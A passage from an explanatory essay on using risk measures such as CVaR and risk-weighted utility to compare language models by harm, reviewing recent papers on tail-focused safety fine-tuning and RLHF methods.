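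Any spectral measure ranks A above C if it gives C's 15 failing prompts more than 2% of the total weight, because C's score is 100 times that weight. Equal weights give those prompts 1.5%, linear weights give them 2.98%, and the worst-5% average gives them 30%. Foellmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* describes spectral measures as mixtures of CVaR at different shares and notes that they respect first- and second-order dominance. So no spectral measure can rank B above A or C, though some produce ties.

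### Ranks instead of severities

Under these rules, a prompt's weight depends on its rank and not on how severe the harm is, so adding harmless prompts can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the developer adds 19,000 prompts that both models answer without harm. The worst 5% now contains 1,000 prompts. A still averages 2 over them, but C averages only 1.5, so C moves ahead of A although neither model has changed.

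Expected disutility can't produce this reversal, because the easy prompts would add the same disutility to both models' totals, whatever the shape of the disutility curve. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not change that preference. Rules that weight prompts by rank can violate the axiom because adding prompts changes which ones count as the worst.

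When models are compared by their average harm on the worst 5% of prompts, the test designer can change which model wins by adding easy prompts. An average from a set of deliberately dangerous prompts also isn't comparable with one from ordinary traffic.

### Buchak's defence and its critics

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is the best-known philosophical defence of weighting by rank. To value a gamble, one starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and the function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the theory reduces to expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of saving three people is worth 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 lives, so someone with this attitude would rather save one person for certain. They can make this choice while valuing every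 life equally, which expected utility would not allow.

If utility is linear in harm, *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives the same scores as linear weights. CVaR uses a more extreme *r*, which is zero until *p* exceeds 95%. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) treats CVaR as a case of Yaari's 1987 dual theory, which also weights by rank but keeps utility linear, whereas Buchak's theory allows it to be curved.

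Buchak argues that people who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is can still reasonably differ on how much a better chance of a good outcome makes up for a worse worst case. That trade-off depends on the whole gamble, so outcomes that two gambles share can affect the choice between them. This is a fair reply to the independence objection when the shares of prompts are real probabilities, but a weaker one when the test's designer simply chose how many easy prompts to include.

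Critics also object that people who follow the theory can change their minds in predictable ways. In the enlarged test, 5% of queries are hard and the models are equally harmless on the rest. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A scores 0.195 and C scores 0.150, so the developer chooses C, but would prefer A after learning that the next query is hard. The developer therefore chooses C knowing that A would look better whenever the choice matters. They might even prefer not to find out what kind of query is coming, whereas expected utility theory never gives anyone a reason to avoid free information.

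Defenders of these rules can reply that a rational person makes a plan and sticks to it, or foresees changing their mind and allows for it. Buchak accepts that cautious people may sometimes reasonably decline free evidence. But a developer who sticks to the plan must use the model that now looks worse for a query known to be hard.

As with a disutility curve, the result depends on whether the weights apply to single responses or to total harm. Over a million independent queries, C's total harm averages about 1.53 million in the worst 5% of cases, well below A's 2 million. If all of C's failures instead come from one emergency with a 1.5% chance of happening, that average is 30 million.

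Finally, it may be better to base a prompt's weight on how bad its harm is than on its rank. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* contrasts Buchak's approach with Bottomley and Williamson's weighted linear utility theory, in which worse outcomes get more weight. Linear rank weights can at most double a prompt's weight, so on a scale with no maximum, A would come out worse than a model that does harm 900 on one prompt in 1,000. Under weighted linear utility, A beats C if a harm of 100 gets more than about 1.34 times the weight of no harm, and the weight can keep rising for worse harms.

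### Uncertainty about which prompts people will send

Even a developer who isn't averse to risk can have a reason to look at the worst prompts, because the 1,000 test prompts may not match what users send. C's failing prompts are 1.5% of the test, but if they made up more than 2% of traffic, C would do more harm than A on average. A's average would stay at 2, because it does the same harm on every prompt.

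CVaR measures this exposure. The average over the worst share *s* equals the highest average harm the same prompts could produce if their mix changed but no prompt's weight rose by more than a factor of 1/*s*. The worst-5% average allows a factor of 20, so C's failing prompts could make up 30% of traffic, which would bring the average harm to 30. The break-even share of 75% allows a factor of only 4/3. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) interprets CVaR as the average loss of the worst-off subpopulation of a given size. So no group of users who send at least 5% of the prompts can suffer an average harm above 30 from C, though the worst 5% of prompts may not come from any real group.

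Allowing every prompt's weight to rise twentyfold is drastic if the developer has good data on most of the traffic. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for a milder case, in which a share 1 − *ε* of traffic follows the known mix and the rest could follow any mix within the limit:

worst average harm = (1 − *ε*) × mean + *ε* × CVaR

With the 5% tail, C's figure passes 2 when *ε* is about 1.8%. If the unknown traffic came from attackers who sent only C's failing prompts, the figure would pass 2 at about 0.5%.

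Planning for the worst mix is still cautious, but about unknown probabilities rather than the spread of harm. A risk-neutral developer who can assign probabilities to the mixes should use the expected share of failing prompts. If that share is as likely to be 1% as 2%, its expected value is still 1.5% and C remains the better choice. But the share can rise much further than it can fall. If there is a 5% chance that it rises tenfold to 15%, and it otherwise stays at 1.5%, its expected value is nearly 2.2% and the developer should choose A.

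Van Oosten and Wang prove that averaging CVaR across candidate mixes can make a model look safer as uncertainty about the mix grows. When beliefs spread out around the same average mix, the averaged CVaR never rises and may fall. The three cases below all have an expected share of 1.5%.

| Share of C's failing prompts in traffic | CVaR (worst 5%), averaged over the mixes |
|---|---|
| 1.5% for certain | 30 |
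| 15% with a 10% chance, otherwise none | 10 |
| 100% with a 1.5% chance, otherwise none | 1.5 |

In the last case C scores better than A, although all of C's failures would come at once. Van Oosten and Wang warn that banks could adopt very dispersed beliefs to reduce the capital they must hold. A developer who reported tail scores could improve those scores in the same way. Van Oosten and Wang's remedy is to build a set of mixes from the developer's beliefs, calculate CVaR for each and take the highest. The set contains only the average mix if the developer is neutral about unknown probabilities, and it grows with the developer's aversion to them and with the spread of the beliefs. Expected disutility avoids the problem because averaging it over the mixes gives the same answer as using the average mix.

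### Limits on how often a model fails

A developer might prefer a simple limit on the share of bad prompts. If at most 1% of prompts may have a harm above 50, the developer accepts A and rejects B and C. If at most 5% may have a harm above 1, the developer rejects A and accepts B and C.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply such a limit to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give the approved safe response. They aim to limit the share of examples on which this drop exceeds a threshold.

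They argue that a limit on the average isn't enough, and prove it with a simple construction. For any limit *μ* on the average and any higher threshold *τ*, a share *α* of prompts can exceed the threshold as long as *ατ* is less than *μ*. The construction sets the harm for that share just above the threshold and the harm for all other prompts at zero. With an average harm of 2 and a threshold of 50, nearly 4% of prompts can exceed the threshold, but no more than 4% can. A low average therefore does limit how often severe failures occur, but less tightly than a developer may want.

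Limits on frequency have the opposite problem, because they ignore how bad the failures are. A limit on how many prompts can exceed a harm of 50 treats a harm of 51 the same as a harm of 100. A limit on CVaR restricts both frequency and severity. If the worst 5% of prompts have an average harm of no more than 50, at most 5% of prompts can exceed 50. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* makes the corresponding point about investments, that a portfolio with a low CVaR necessarily has a low value at risk, which is the loss level where the tail begins.

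Gradient-based training can't use a yes-or-no count directly, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth function that is never lower than the count. One option is *e*^(*β*(*h* − *τ*)), where *h* is the worsening, *τ* is the threshold and *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. The limit then applies to average exponential disutility, so it again depends on how severe the harms are. If at most 5% of prompts may have a harm above 50, C meets that limit, with 1.5%, but fails the exponential version for every value of *β*.

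For their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab used a straight ramp instead. At their settings, this amounts to requiring that the average worsening be at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. By the CVaR formula above, this also keeps the average worsening over the worst 5% of examples to 0.1 or less. The constraint is therefore close to the kind of average they criticise, except that improvements on some examples can't offset damage on others.

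The researchers tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other half taught sentiment analysis, news classification or mathematics. A classifier then estimated the probability that a model's response to each of 700 harmful prompts was harmful, and the researchers counted responses with estimates above 0.4 as harmful.

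On the sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful share for Qwen-3.5-4B from 35% to 55%, while the method left it at 34%. On mathematics, the method kept the share at 36%, compared with 64% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was only 27%, compared with 63%. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the method kept the harmful share near its level before fine-tuning on all three tasks, but the tail got worse, with the 90th percentile of the classifier's estimates rising from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. Two rival methods had lower 90th percentiles on every task.

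The experiments also don't show how much the tail constraint contributed, because none of them compared the algorithm with a version that used an ordinary limit on the average instead. On the one model and task where the researchers varied the permitted share of violations, changing it from 1% to 20% hardly affected the results.

### Training against a whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost, a learned score for harm, below a limit. RAD compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. It works as follows:

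1. Sort the costs of each model's responses.
2. At each position in the two lists, record how much lower the new model's cost is. Count zero if it is higher.
3. Average these improvements, with extra weight on the worst positions if desired.
4. Train the model to be helpful while keeping the weighted average improvement above a set level.

Chittepu and colleagues present this as a requirement of first-order dominance, but a model can meet the published constraint while its worst responses get worse. Suppose the new model, C, is better than the reference model, A, by 2 at 98.5% of positions and worse by 98 at the other 1.5%. The constraint counts those losses as zero, so C would pass any required average improvement up to 1.97, and would still pass if its severe failures were ten times as bad. Weighting only the worst 10% of positions makes this harder, but a model can still pass because of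 gains at the milder end of that tail while its most extreme responses get worse.

The paper's guarantee of lower spectral risk holds only if the new model is no worse at any position. Chittepu and colleagues write that losses at positions where it is worse typically approach zero by the end of training, but they report only total gains minus total losses, which can't confirm this. Limiting the losses directly could ensure that the condition is met.

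They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF. The cost model scored responses to the BeaverTails test prompts. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses or declared a tie.

| Method | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
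|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 25% | 26% |

The version that weights the worst 10% gives the clearest evidence that training can improve the worst responses while making the average worse. Compared with Safe RLHF, its average cost was lower over the worst 10% of responses but higher overall, and both differences were large relative to the variation between three training runs. It was also less helpful, according to the reward model. The versions with power, exponential and Wang weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

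The cost model that guided training also judged the BeaverTails results, so some of the gains may come from fitting its quirks. HarmBench had an independent judge, but its win counts ignore margins, so they can't show whether the worst failures became milder. For several versions, the HarmBench differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

### Risk within a single response

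Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, also use CVaR in training, but apply it to variation among the ways a response could continue. Language models write one token at a time, and many continuations are possible after each token. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment, evaluates these continuations by CVaR or by entropic risk (which is based on exponential disutility) instead of by their average. It trains the model first to be helpful and then to be safe.

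Penalising rare harmful continuations of a given prompt suits a model with a 2% chance of harm on every prompt. It helps much less with a model that always fails on 2% of prompts, because nearly all continuations of those prompts are bad and an ordinary average over continuations already reflects the harm. The training objective still averages across prompts.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method was both more helpful and safer than Safe RLHF. DeepSeek-R1 scored safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and their method's scores varied less than those of rival methods. Such a small set provides little evidence about rare failures. If the prompts were a random sample, a model with no severe failures on any of them could still have a true severe-failure rate of about 3.5%.

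Zhang and colleagues also used R-Judge, a set of 569 interactions that tests how well a model recognises unsafe behaviour. The entropic version caught 91% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 69% of the safe ones, while the CVaR version caught 81% and wrongly flagged 51%. The CVaR version therefore missed about twice as many unsafe cases, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the more conservative of the two.
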